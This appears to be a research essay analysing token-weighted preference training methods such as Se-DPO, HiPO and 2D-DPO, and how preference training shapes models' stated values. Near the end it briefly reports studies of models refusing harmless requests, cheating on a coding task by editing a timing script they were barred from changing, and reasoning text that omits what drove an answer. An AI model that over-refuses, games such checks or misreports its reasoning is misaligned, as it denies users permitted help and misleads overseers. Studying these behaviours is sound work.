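π*(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) = π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) × exp(rₜ / βₜ) / Zₜ

A token with a smaller βₜ can move further from the reference model. Taking logarithms gives a reward of βₜ times the token's log-ratio, plus a constant for that position. By this formula, a smaller βₜ should give the token's log-ratio less weight in the margin. The Se-DPO loss does the reverse:

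m = Σₜ cₜ⁺ β aₜ⁺ − Σₜ cₜ⁻ β aₜ⁻, where cₜ = β / βₜ

With β at 0.1 and βₜ at 0.05, the derivation would multiply the token's log-ratio by 0.05, but the loss multiplies it by 0.2. Zhao and colleagues call the loss an approximation for a reason unrelated to this mismatch, which is that the position constants don't cancel between the two responses. fDPO's loss places β where the derivation does and relies on a larger β for faster learning. Se-DPO associates a smaller β with more freedom to move, then inverts it to get a larger weight. Both methods multiply the log-ratios they emphasize by a larger number.

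To choose the weights, Zhao and colleagues ask which ones would minimise the noise in the margin while keeping the total signal constant. If the noise in different tokens is independent, the answer is

cₜ ∝ |rₜ| / vₜ

where rₜ is the token's true reward and vₜ is the variance of the noise in its estimate. Of two tokens with equal rewards, one with four times the variance gets a quarter of the weight. True rewards aren't available, so the method uses the size of the implied reward instead. As a guide to the noise, it uses the reference model's uncertainty at that position. A small neural network turns these two numbers into a weight, and the weights in each response average 1.

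This may help with a word like "Happy", because the reference model is uncertain about how to begin and the method can reduce that token's weight. But the network trains on the same preference loss as the language model. It can lower that loss by moving weight towards tokens that have already moved in the right direction, even if the language model doesn't change. If the language model learns friendly phrasing first, Se-DPO could reinforce it.

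With Llama 3 8B Instruct, Se-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 38.2% to 47.4%, and the Arena-Hard score from 36.2% to 43.3%. Its AlpacaEval 2 responses were about 20% longer than DPO's. A version that fixed the weights after the first 4% of training scored only 38.3% on Arena-Hard. The log-ratios are still small and noisy at that point, so this is a weak test of fixed weights in general. Weights taken from a finished DPO run would make a fairer comparison.

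On MT-Bench, the same Llama model's score fell from 8.2 with DPO to 6.9 with Se-DPO, and from 8.0 to 7.4 when a different reward model had labelled the training pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model, trained by adjusting a small set of added parameters, improved from 7.9 to 8.3. In the run that scored 7.4, the model got between 9.4 and 9.6 for writing, roleplay, science and humanities, but only 4.5 for reasoning, 4.6 for coding and 3.9 for mathematics.

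There are no such category scores for DPO, but its overall score implies that its scores for reasoning, coding and mathematics add up to at least 13.6, even if it scored a perfect 10 in the other five categories. Se-DPO's scores for the same three add up to 13.0. The token weights that improved the model's win rates in general conversation therefore made it worse, on balance, at the tasks that depend most on reasoning.

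## Does more weight on reasoning produce better reasoning?

The fDPO study changed β only slightly and scored only final answers, so it doesn't show whether extra weight on reasoning improves the reasoning itself. Hierarchical Preference Optimization (HiPO; Kachroo, Caraeni and colleagues, 2026) splits each response into a restatement of the question, a series of reasoning steps and a final answer, and gives each segment its own DPO loss. This allows a more extreme test, because HiPO can train one segment and ignore the others.

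### A separate loss for each segment

With q for the restatement, r for the reasoning, a for the answer and y for the whole response, the HiPO loss is

L = w_q L_q + w_r L_r + w_a L_a + w_y L_y

L_y is the ordinary DPO loss. Each segment's loss has the same form but counts only that segment's tokens:

Lₛ = −log σ( β (Aₛ⁺ − Aₛ⁻) )

Unlike fDPO, HiPO doesn't put all the segments inside one sigmoid. The coefficient on a reasoning token is

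β × [ w_r σ( −β (A_r⁺ − A_r⁻) ) + w_y σ(−m) ]

and progress on the restatement can shrink only the w_y term. One HiPO setting has weights of 0.2 for the restatement, 0.5 for the reasoning, 0.2 for the answer and 0.1 for the whole response. Suppose β is 0.1, the restatement has contributed 30 before multiplication by β, and the other segments have contributed nothing. The push on the reasoning is then still 85% of its starting value, compared with 9% under ordinary DPO. If saturation were the main obstacle to learning to reason, HiPO should help a great deal.

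The training pairs came from Math Stack Exchange. GPT-4.1 rewrote both answers in each pair into the three segments, and Kachroo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rewritten pairs. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) and *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) also separate reasoning from answers, but to make models safer.

### Training one segment at a time

One set of runs put all the weight on a single segment. The tests were five sets of mathematics problems, from GSM8K's school problems to AIME24's hard competition problems. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the original instruction-trained model, in percentage points.

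| Model | Segment trained | All five tests | Without AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | whole response (DPO) | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen | restatement only | +4.5 | +6.3 |
| Qwen | reasoning only | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Qwen | answer only | −6.5 | −7.0 |
| Llama | whole response (DPO) | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Llama | restatement only | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Llama | reasoning only | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| Llama | answer only | −2.1 | −1.6 |

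Training only the restatement helped Qwen most, by 4.46 points, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76.2% to 87.4%. For Llama, training only the reasoning gave the best average, a gain of 1.57 points. But that gain came entirely from AIME24, where Llama's score rose by 11 points. On the other four tests, Llama lost accuracy on average whichever segment it trained on.

Llama's score on AIME24 rose from 7.3% to 18.3%, but the test has only 30 questions, so the gain is about three questions. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine models on small mathematics tests and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between random seeds. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. The HiPO scores don't correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, so they are probably averages over repeated attempts. Averaging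 makes each score steadier, but the model could still score differently on another 30 questions.

Training on only the answer hurt both models, possibly because of how the pairs are structured. In the pens pair, "£24" is the right conclusion to draw from "12 times 2 is 24". An answer-only loss doesn't directly correct that false working. It makes "£24" less likely to follow the false working, while "£8" has little room to become more likely after correct working. The model may therefore lower the loss most easily by no longer drawing the conclusion that its working implies. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because many rejected answers on Stack Exchange are probably not wrong.

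### Moving the weight in stages

Kachroo and colleagues also trained each model in three stages, with five passes through the data in each. The restatement had the largest weight in stage 1 (0.60), and the reasoning had the largest in stage 2 (0.50). In stage 3, the restatement had 0.35 and the reasoning 0.30. Changes are again measured in points from the original model.

| Model | Training | Minerva | AIME24 | Gaokao 2023 | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average |
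|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | DPO | +0.6 | −3.7 | −1.1 | +1.6 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Qwen | after stage 1 | −0.6 | −2.3 | +0.9 | +2.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Qwen | after stage 2 | +2.8 | +0.3 | +3.6 | +9.2 | +2.6 | +3.7 |
| Qwen | after stage 3 | −0.6 | −1.0 | +2.5 | +13.9 | +6.4 | +4.2 |
| Llama | DPO | −3.1 | −1.7 | −1.3 | −0.5 | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| Llama | after stage 1 | +2.9 | +1.7 | +3.2 | +1.5 | 0.0 | +1.8 |
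| Llama | after stage 2 | +0.6 | −7.3 | +1.9 | +1.8 | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Llama | after stage 3 | −4.2 | −6.7 | +0.4 | +3.7 | +0.2 | −1.3 |

These results contradict the earlier ones for both models. Qwen gained most from the restatement when it trained on one segment, but the stage that gave the restatement more weight had almost no effect on it. Llama, which had seemed to benefit from reasoning, did best after the restatement stage and got worse when the weight moved to reasoning. Each stage continues training from the previous one at a lower learning rate, so differences between rows could also come from the extra training.

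### What the HiPO comparison leaves out

The HiPO runs trained on responses rewritten by GPT-4.1, while the DPO baseline trained on the original, unsegmented ones. Part of any advantage over DPO could therefore come from learning from a much stronger model's writing. Running ordinary DPO on the rewritten responses, which is HiPO with all the weight on L_y, would control for this. The paper mentions collapsing the segments into a single preference score, but its results tables don't include such a run.

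The rewriting can also put part of the reasoning into the restatement, because GPT-4.1 was told to turn the question into an elaborate one with "more explanations or context for answering the original query". For the pens, the restatement might point out that £2 is the price of a group of three, which the wrong response misses. Qwen's gain from the restatement is therefore weak evidence that simply repeating a question helps.

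GPT-4.1 also had to keep the preferred response better than the rejected one. It could do this by improving only one segment and leaving the others about equal, but HiPO treats all three preferred segments as better.

GPT-4.1 then rated the trained models' responses for coherence, accuracy and progress towards the goal. Among the Llama models trained on one segment, the restatement-only model scored highest on most criteria, even though its accuracy on the five tests had fallen by 2 points. A judge model may well give higher ratings to responses that resemble its own writing.

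### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

If the HiPO weights don't explain when reasoning improves, the training pairs might. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if both are worse than what it already writes.

The clearest demonstration concerns style. Geng and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response and trained it on responses with only two or three.

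| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation training moved the model towards using three headings. Preference training taught it that more headings are better, and it eventually turned nearly every word into a heading. A difference of one heading was enough to cause this because the preferred response had the extra heading in every pair.

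The method also works for more useful qualities. Geng and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model write the preferred responses and a 1.5-billion-parameter one write the rejected responses, with no judge checking which was better. Training Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model on these pairs with DPO raised its average score on 11 tests from 57.2% to 63.4%. The original Tülu 3 pairs, whose responses came from much stronger models, raised it to 63.0%.

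Geng and colleagues also analysed a simplified case, in which two teachers label points as positive or negative and a student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels. Represent each teacher and the truth by a vector of length one, and call them c, r and θ*. The average update to the student is proportional to c − r, and its component in the direction of the truth is

(c − r) · θ* = α_c − α_r

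where α_c and α_r measure how closely each teacher agrees with the truth. With values of 0.3 and 0.1, both teachers are poor, but their difference still has a component of 0.2 in the right direction. Errors that the teachers share cancel out.

The rest of c − r contains every other difference between the teachers. The student improves only if this remainder doesn't reinforce the student's own errors too strongly. In the proof, random errors in many dimensions rarely reinforce them that much, but a consistent stylistic habit could. If the larger model reasons better and also restates every question, the pairs contain both differences, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the student to learn only one.

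### What did the model learn, if not correctness?

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied which differences matter for reasoning. They had a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model write several solutions to each of 3,500 problems, then used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on each of the four combinations of correct and incorrect final answers. The larger model averaged about 71.1% on seven mathematics tests before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards, depending on the combination. The usual arrangement, with a correct solution preferred to an incorrect one, helped most, and pairs of two incorrect solutions helped least.

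Comparing two wrong solutions can plausibly be informative. A response that divides the pens into four groups but wrongly totals the cost as £6 uses a better method than one that multiplies 12 by 2. Preferring the £6 response could teach the model to group the pens.

The model also improved when it was trained to prefer the incorrect solution to the correct one, which is much harder to explain. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning process. But all these solutions came from the same model, and the incorrect ones presumably contained worse reasoning on average, so training on the reversed pairs should then have favoured worse reasoning. In an experiment by Geng and colleagues, reversing the labels did lower performance. A Llama model's average score fell by 0.7 points when it was trained to prefer a smaller model's responses to its own.

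The improvement may have little to do with the labels. Lee and colleagues selected the best-performing checkpoint from shortly before training converged, and picking the best of several noisy scores can produce a small apparent gain even if the model hasn't improved. DPO could also have changed something that helps in either direction, such as how often the model finishes its answer within the length limit. A run with random labels and the same checkpoint selection would show how large a gain to expect when the labels carry no information about quality.

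A further experiment used 16,500 pairs, with preferred solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a 3-billion-parameter model. A judge model scored each solution from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

- factuality, meaning correct use of the facts in the problem
- strategy coherence, or whether the overall plan suits the problem
- step coherence, or whether each step follows from the one before
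- computational precision
- the share of the text that is useful

Lee and colleagues then trained only on the pairs with the largest difference on one criterion. Training on the full set gave 60% on the harder mathematics tests, and training on 5,000 selected pairs came within 0.65 points of that. Selecting pairs by step coherence worked most consistently.

This fits the idea that the link between steps is the decisive part of a response. However, the criteria are hard to separate, because 87.1% of the top 1,000 pairs by gap in step coherence also had the largest gaps in strategy coherence. The study compared the selected pairs with the full set but not with 5,000 random pairs, which might have done nearly as well if the full set was larger than necessary. The judge also scored whole solutions, so a large gap in coherence doesn't show which step made the difference.

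### Scoring every sentence

*2D-DPO* looks for the difference at a finer scale. GPT-4o scored each sentence of a response for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, and a weighted average of these gave the sentence a single score, ρ. The method takes the best sentences of the preferred response and the worst of the rejected one, in equal numbers, and matches them up. Each match gets its own sigmoid:

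L = −Σₖ log σ( β ρₖ⁺ Aₖ⁺ − β ρₖ⁻ Aₖ⁻ )

The rejected response about pens has two sentences, so only two of the four preferred sentences would count toward the loss. If the judge gave its highest scores to the reasoning and the final answer, the greeting and the restatement would be left out. Unlike HiPO, the method doesn't match sentences by function, so in other pairs it could compare a greeting with a calculation.

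| Training | Qwen2 7B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 30.7% | 25.4% | 27.1% |
| DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 25.9% | 31.7% |
| Sentence scores for helpfulness only | 29.8% | 31.1% | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| Sentence scores for all five qualities | 30.3% | 31.5% | 27.0% | 32.1% |

The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates. Scoring sentences gave slightly better results than DPO on every test, but the Arena-Hard gains of about one point are within the margins of error of about two points either way. When the researchers rated Qwen's responses on each quality separately, the training methods differed very little in correctness, and the gains were in qualities such as completeness and clarity. None of the main tests measures mathematical reasoning, so the study shows that detailed scores can improve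 general answers slightly, but not that they improve reasoning.

### Rewarding the end of a solution

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids relying on a judge's opinion of the reasoning, because a program checks each final answer against a known one. GRPO, the most common version, turns a solution's reward R into an advantage by comparing it with the rewards of other solutions to the same problem:

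advantage = ( R − mean of R ) / standard deviation of R

Suppose two of eight solutions are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one. The correct solutions get an advantage of 1.73 and the incorrect ones −0.58. Every token in a solution gets that solution's advantage, so a program can verify the answer without identifying the step that produced it. *CreditFilter* (2026) calls this credit assignment the central open problem of the field.

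Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, took tokens that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was uncertain about, replaced each with the most likely alternative, and sampled 32 endings from both versions. Replacing tokens near the beginning of a response changed the accuracy of the final answer considerably, while replacing those near the end had little effect.

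Deng and colleagues added a bonus to the advantage, favouring either the start or the end of each solution, and increased the penalty in the same way when the solution was wrong. Favouring the end gave higher accuracy than favouring the start or adding no bonus, although one might have expected favouring the start to work best.

In the final version, they applied a small bonus for later tokens during 100 steps, after the model's rapid early improvement had ended.

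| Test | Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | With later-token bonus | Qwen2.5 Math 7B, GRPO | With later-token bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 27.1% | 33.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 15.4% | 17.1% | 25.0% | 22.9% |
| AMC 2023 | 59.4% | 63.4% | 67.8% | 71.6% |
| MATH500 | 80.8% | 81.3% | 86.7% | 86.5% |
| Average | 44.2% | 45.5% | 51.6% | 53.7% |

Most of the gain comes from tests with 30 or 40 questions, and the bonus made almost no difference on MATH500, the largest test. In the direct comparison, responses averaged 1,146 tokens when the bonus favoured the end and 904 when it favoured the start, so some of the benefit may come from longer responses.

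*Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) found something similar in models that also learn to write less. Weights that rose over the course of a solution improved accuracy faster, while weights that fell shortened the responses more.

The two findings about position are compatible, because replacing a token shows how much the outcome depends on it, while the bonus shows how much the model can still gain from training on it. By the time the bonus took effect, the model may already have learned to begin well, leaving more to improve at the end. *Not only where, But when* (2026) argues more generally that methods for weighting tokens have neglected the order in which a model should learn them.

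### Easy to learn is not the same as unimportant

Training on a segment that is easy to learn can still be useful, because how easily a segment is learned is separate from its influence, which is how much the quality of the rest of the response depends on it.

| | Little influence on the result | Large influence on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | "Happy to help!" | a restatement that makes the right method more likely |
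| Hard to learn | an unusual turn of phrase | choosing "four groups of three" |

Suppose a model uses the correct method for the pens 80% of the time after restating the question and 60% of the time otherwise. If training raises the frequency of restatements from 10% to 90%, the model will use the correct method 78% of the time instead of 62%, even though its reasoning after any given opening hasn't changed. A training method that gave less weight to the restatement because it was too easy could lose this gain.

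There is some evidence that earlier text has this kind of influence. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* took correct solutions, removed the statements of the final answer, and changed the remaining mentions of it by 1 or 10. It then gave a model either the correct or the altered text as the model's own first step. A 7-billion-parameter model reached the right answer 94.8% of the time after the correct text and 28.5% after the altered text. Because this first step contained nearly the whole solution, the result shows that models seldom recover from an early mistake, but not that the opening sentence is decisive.

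In *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models mainly on the openings of the models' own solutions, some as short as 8 tokens, along with a small share of complete solutions. They didn't check whether any of the solutions were correct. The results matched those of training on complete solutions selected for correct answers, and training took about a quarter of the time.

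Yet the same study found that a solution's opening barely predicted whether it would succeed. Ji and colleagues sampled 32 endings from various points in correct and incorrect solutions, which directly estimates the hₜ in Young's theorem. After four tokens, a mathematical Qwen model went on to reach the right answer 85.7% of the time if the original solution was correct and 86.1% if it was incorrect, so the mistakes came later. An opening may still be useful if it makes the model start systematically on problems where it otherwise wouldn't. Comparing the openings a model already uses can miss this benefit, because they may all be about equally good.

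Stock openings do not always help. Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026), in *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, varied the proportion of SFT examples that included an introductory sentence. When every example included one, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.7% to 72.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model, hardly changed for a 7-billion-parameter model, and fell from 55.0% to 51.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each score comes from 300 questions and has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so even the largest change could partly be chance.

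The distinction also helps explain how D²PO and fDPO can both improve on DPO even though their weights are nearly opposite. Either method could improve results by changing the parts of a response that the model learns easily, the parts that influence the rest of the response, or both.

### Designing a fair test

A fair test would train every model on the same segmented pairs and change only the weight on each segment. Ideally, each problem would have a good and a poor restatement, with both good and poor reasoning written for each one. Researchers could then build pairs that differ in just one segment and know which version is better. This is easiest with short, artificial problems, since a good line of reasoning may not make sense after a poor restatement.

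The runs should also change the model by the same total amount. If each word of the preferred pens response is one token, doubling the weight on its 12 words of reasoning raises the total weight from 31 to 43, so any improvement might come from stronger training overall. Multiplying all the weights by 31/43 restores the total, with a weight of 1.44 on the reasoning and 0.72 on the rest. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also keeps the mean unchanged when it redistributes credit among the tokens of a solution.

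Equal total weight still doesn't guarantee equal updates. AdamW, the optimizer in the HiPO runs, rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients, so multiplying the whole loss by a constant has little effect. Researchers should therefore measure how far each model has moved, for example by its KL divergence from the reference, and compare models that have moved equally far. One control should put the extra weight on a random stretch of text the same length as the reasoning. If that works equally well, the benefit doesn't depend on putting the weight on the reasoning.

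Scoring each segment separately requires responses that combine text from the reference model and the trained model. *Sparse but Critical* did this with single tokens, and the same idea works for whole segments. Either model writes the restatement, and then either model continues with the reasoning and answer. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Restatement by | Reasoning by reference model | Reasoning by trained model |
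|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 54% |
| Trained model | 58% | 65% |

Training improved accuracy by 15 points in total. The trained model's restatements add 8 points when the reference model does the reasoning, and its reasoning adds 4 points when the reference model writes the restatement. The remaining 3 points appear only when the trained model writes both. If extra weight on reasoning works as intended, it should raise accuracy when the trained model reasons from the reference model's restatement (top right cell). A gain only when the reference model reasons from the trained model's restatement (bottom left cell) would mean that the trained model had learned to set up problems better.

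The test set has to be large enough to detect such differences. At an accuracy of about 50%, distinguishing a 2-point difference from chance takes roughly 5,000 independent questions per model, though fewer may be enough if both models answer the same ones. Researchers also need to repeat the training with several different seeds, and they should choose checkpoints using questions that aren't in the test set.

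Experiments should also vary the weights over the course of training. *Balanced Thinking* (2026), an SFT method, gives reasoning and answer separate losses that don't depend on their length, and gradually moves weight from the reasoning to the answer. Training on a segment may be useless at the start but worthwhile later. The easiest first experiment would be one run of ordinary DPO on GPT-4.1's rewritten responses in the existing HiPO data, which would show how much of the gain comes from the separate losses.

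## What preference training teaches a model about values

A poor judgment about privacy or fairness can be harder to notice than an arithmetic error, especially in a polite, well-organised response. If preference training changes tone sooner than reasoning, a model might learn to sound as if it holds a value before it can apply it. Whether this happens depends on what counts as learning a value and on how the responses in the training pairs differ.

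### Stating a value, acting on it and reasoning from it

Value learning here means training that makes a model's behaviour depend on a general consideration, such as privacy or honesty, wherever it is relevant. A model can state a value, act on it or reason from it, and it may do one of these without the others. With privacy, it states the value when it writes that people have a right to confidential medical records. It acts on the value when it leaves patients' names out of a report that doesn't need them. It reasons from the value if, when asked to find out who wrote an anonymous complaint, it works out whom the answer would expose and lets that affect its decision.

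Statements are the easiest of these to measure, because a researcher can ask the model directly. Measuring actions requires a realistic task. Reasoning is the hardest to measure, because the text a model writes before its answer may leave out what led to the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) examines this problem.

### Two models that refuse the same requests

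Suppose two models refuse exactly the same requests in a safety test. When asked how to read a partner's messages without the partner knowing, both reply, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." One model has learned a habit of opening with an apology whenever a prompt resembles those that led to refusals in training, and the words "without them knowing" are enough to trigger it. The other refuses because the request would expose someone's private messages without their consent, and it would help if that weren't the case.

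The safety test can't tell these models apart, but changing the case can.

| Change to the case | Habit model | Reasons model |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants to plan a surprise party "without them knowing" | may refuse | helps |
| The partner has asked the user to look for an address in the messages | may refuse | helps |
| The request is the same but in unfamiliar words | may help | refuses |
| The model can open the messages itself and doesn't have to write a reply | may open them | leaves them closed |

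Asking the models to explain their refusals is a weaker test, because the habit model could have learned to follow its apology with a sentence about privacy. Another test would be to disable the part of the network that represents consent, if researchers could find it. The reasons model should then start making mistakes about whom to refuse, while the habit model should behave as before.

Real models probably lie somewhere between these extremes. A habit can also be a good way to act on a value, since people who never read other people's letters don't usually deliberate about it each time. Habits become a problem in unfamiliar cases. Shallow safety alignment could produce something like the habit model, but Young's theorem predicts the same early changes when the opening of a response determines the outcome, so we can't tell which model we have from where the changes occur.

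### The argument and its weak points

The worry about values rests on three premises:

1. A value shows mainly in substantive judgments, such as whether to open the messages.
2. Preference training changes the easiest features first.
3. The manner of a value, such as an apology or a caring tone, is easier to learn than the judgment.

If all three premises are true, preference training may teach a model how to express a value before it teaches the value's content. The conclusion doesn't follow without the last premise, which is easy to overlook.

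Some values concern how a model says things as well as what it says. A model that gives a patient the right odds of recovery but sounds certain when the evidence is weak is not being fully honest. Kindness and respect depend even more on how the model speaks. The first premise works best for values that require the model to weigh competing considerations.

The earlier studies give some support to the premise that a model learns easy features first, but it may still learn harder ones later. Like the greeting in the pens pair, a caring tone shouldn't do much harm if it appears in both good and bad decisions. SFT has also usually taught the model some way of responding to moral questions before preference training begins.

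The last premise is the most doubtful. Pretraining includes a great deal of text about privacy, so a language model may already recognise a violation before preference training begins. Preference training would then only have to connect that recognition to a decision, which might be no harder than learning a greeting.

### When the value is the easy part

Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, studied how quickly DPO teaches different attitudes. They used an Anthropic dataset of personas, which include character traits, religions and moral theories. Each persona has 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't. They asked the model whether it would say something like each statement, and used DPO to train it to prefer "Yes" for statements that fit the persona and "No" for the rest.

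They began by training only the output layer of Llama 2 7B, which makes the mathematics simple. Let μ⁺ be the model's average hidden state after reading the statements that fit, and μ⁻ the average after the others. The first DPO update to the direction that separates "Yes" from "No" is then proportional to

μ⁺ − μ⁻

Im and Li call the length of this vector the persona's distinguishability. They prove an upper limit on how far the weights can move, which is proportional to distinguishability and the number of steps. This limit doesn't guarantee fast learning, but under stricter conditions they also prove a minimum rate at which the model's dividing line between "Yes" and "No" turns towards the best direction. That rate is also proportional to distinguishability.

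In their experiments, Im and Li trained either the output layer alone or the whole model. In both cases, the loss fell fastest for the most distinguishable personas. Of the five personas they compared, "subscribes to Buddhism" was the most distinguishable and "subscribes to average utilitarianism" the least, probably because statements about Buddhism contain more distinctive words, whereas average utilitarianism differs from similar theories in a detail of how to add up welfare. Im and Li repeated the main results with Mistral 7B.

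When a model learns several personas at once, they compete. If bᵢ is the vector μ⁺ − μ⁻ for persona i, the first update follows the average of all the vectors, b̄, and the improvement on persona i is proportional to b̄ · bᵢ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that warmth has the vector (4, 0) and willingness to correct the user has (0, 1). The average is (2, 0.5), so the first update improves warmth 16 times as much as correction. If the vector for correction were (−1, 1) instead, its dot product with the new average, (1.5, 0.5), would be −1, and the update would make the model less willing to correct users even though half the training data rewards correction.

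Im and Li found this kind of priority in real training. When they trained pairs of personas together, personas that differed greatly in priority learned at clearly different speeds, while a pair with similar priorities had similar loss curves.

These results support the premise that models learn easy features first, but they count against the idea that values are always hard to learn. The model learned a religious commitment the fastest of the five because the data marked it clearly. The experiment also doesn't test manner against judgment, since each response is a single word with no opening or reasoning. The model learned to state an attitude when asked.

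An attitude learned through DPO may be easy to reverse. Im and Li took DPO-trained models and trained them again with the labels swapped. These models learned the opposite attitudes faster than a Llama model without DPO training did, because the earlier training had moved the two groups of statements further apart. On the HH-RLHF dataset, the early steps of retraining undid most of the original training.

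### *Value Drifts*

Every pair in the persona data contrasts two attitudes. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined how much of this contrast ordinary training data contain. They tracked the views of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through SFT and then preference optimization.

Their test has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. A model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The model's value on a topic is the average of these probabilities. Drift is the change in that average between two points in training, so a rise in support from 0.3 to 0.5 is a drift of 0.2. In a sample of 100 responses, GPT-4o's judgments matched the researchers' 92% of the time.

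SFT changed the models' stances early and substantially. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was near its peak after 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, it hardly became more neutral, but its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts match the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive, though neither dataset's creators set out to teach views on immigration.

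In a sample of 500 neutral examples from WildChat, 62% were refusals of some sort, and only 38% engaged with both sides. The stance measure gives a model the same neutral score whether it has weighed the arguments or learned to decline.

The researchers then continued training with UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using DPO, SimPO and PPO, a common RLHF algorithm. They describe the resulting drift as minimal, but that doesn't fit every run. On three topics with reported UltraFeedback figures, DPO raised support by at most 0.07 and lowered neutrality by 0.10 to 0.13. SimPO, however, raised support for action on climate change by 0.27.

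To explain the small drift, Bhatia and colleagues measured the difference in stance between the two responses in each pair, which they call the value gap. It was very small in most pairs. The responses differed mainly in surface qualities such as length, tone and writing style. This supports the argument's conclusion but weakens one of its premises. A model trained on these data may well learn manner rather than judgment because the paired responses differ little in judgment.

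### What happened when the pairs disagreed

Bhatia and colleagues next built pairs with a wide value gap. For each of 9,453 prompts from the two preference datasets, a large Qwen model wrote one response supporting a value and one opposing it. One set of runs trained models to prefer the supporting responses, and another used the same pairs with the labels reversed. The table shows results averaged over the 11 topics for models that had been trained on WildChat. Each figure is the change in the probability of the stance the model was trained to prefer.

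| Method | Llama 3 3B, support preferred | Llama 3 3B, opposition preferred | Qwen 3 4B, support preferred | Qwen 3 4B, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 | +0.44 | +0.23 |
| SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.15 | 0.00 |

DPO can change a model's stated values after SFT. On abortion, it raised Llama's support by 0.84 when the preference pairs favoured support, and its opposition by 0.90 when they favoured opposition. The researchers argue that DPO strengthens views the model already leans towards and shifts it only part of the way towards others. The Qwen averages fit that claim, but Llama moved slightly further on average when the pairs favoured opposition.

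The differences between methods are harder to interpret. DPO used a learning rate 20 times higher than PPO and SimPO, which could account for some of its larger effect. PPO also doesn't always preserve a model's values. When it started from an Alpaca-trained model instead of a WildChat-trained one, it raised the preferred opposition by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.27 for DPO. But the paper gives identical drift figures for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models, so one set is probably a copying error, and it isn't clear which model these numbers describe.

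The new pairs may have worked partly because of their topics, as well as the wide gap. They all concern the tested topics, while UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF cover everything from recipes to code. Training on the same 9,453 prompts with their original responses would show how much of the drift comes from the topics alone.

The new responses also express values unusually explicitly. The Qwen model was instructed to reflect its assigned value clearly in every response, and one answer on abortion describes its writer as a pro-choice advocate. A model could learn to add such declarations without learning to weigh values. Bhatia and colleagues measured only what the models wrote about a topic, so their results show that preference training can change stated values, but not whether it changes actions or reasoning.

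### The follow-up on Gemini

*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a 2026 Google DeepMind study by Josh Engels and three colleagues, extends the finding about SFT to much larger models and to some kinds of behaviour. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, gave them Gemini's usual SFT and no further training, and compared them with the released models.

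The tests went beyond stated opinions. Some measured how often a model made the wrong choice in a dilemma, answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Another gave the model a coding task with a timing script that it wasn't allowed to edit, and measured how often it cheated. The researchers also looked for various behaviours in the models' responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The SFT-only and released models scored very similarly throughout, which the team hadn't expected.

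If later training had taught Gemini most of its values, the SFT-only models should have done worse. The comparison shows only that later training had little net effect on these measures in this case, not that it can't teach values. Engels and colleagues warn against assuming the same of other model families or future versions of Gemini.

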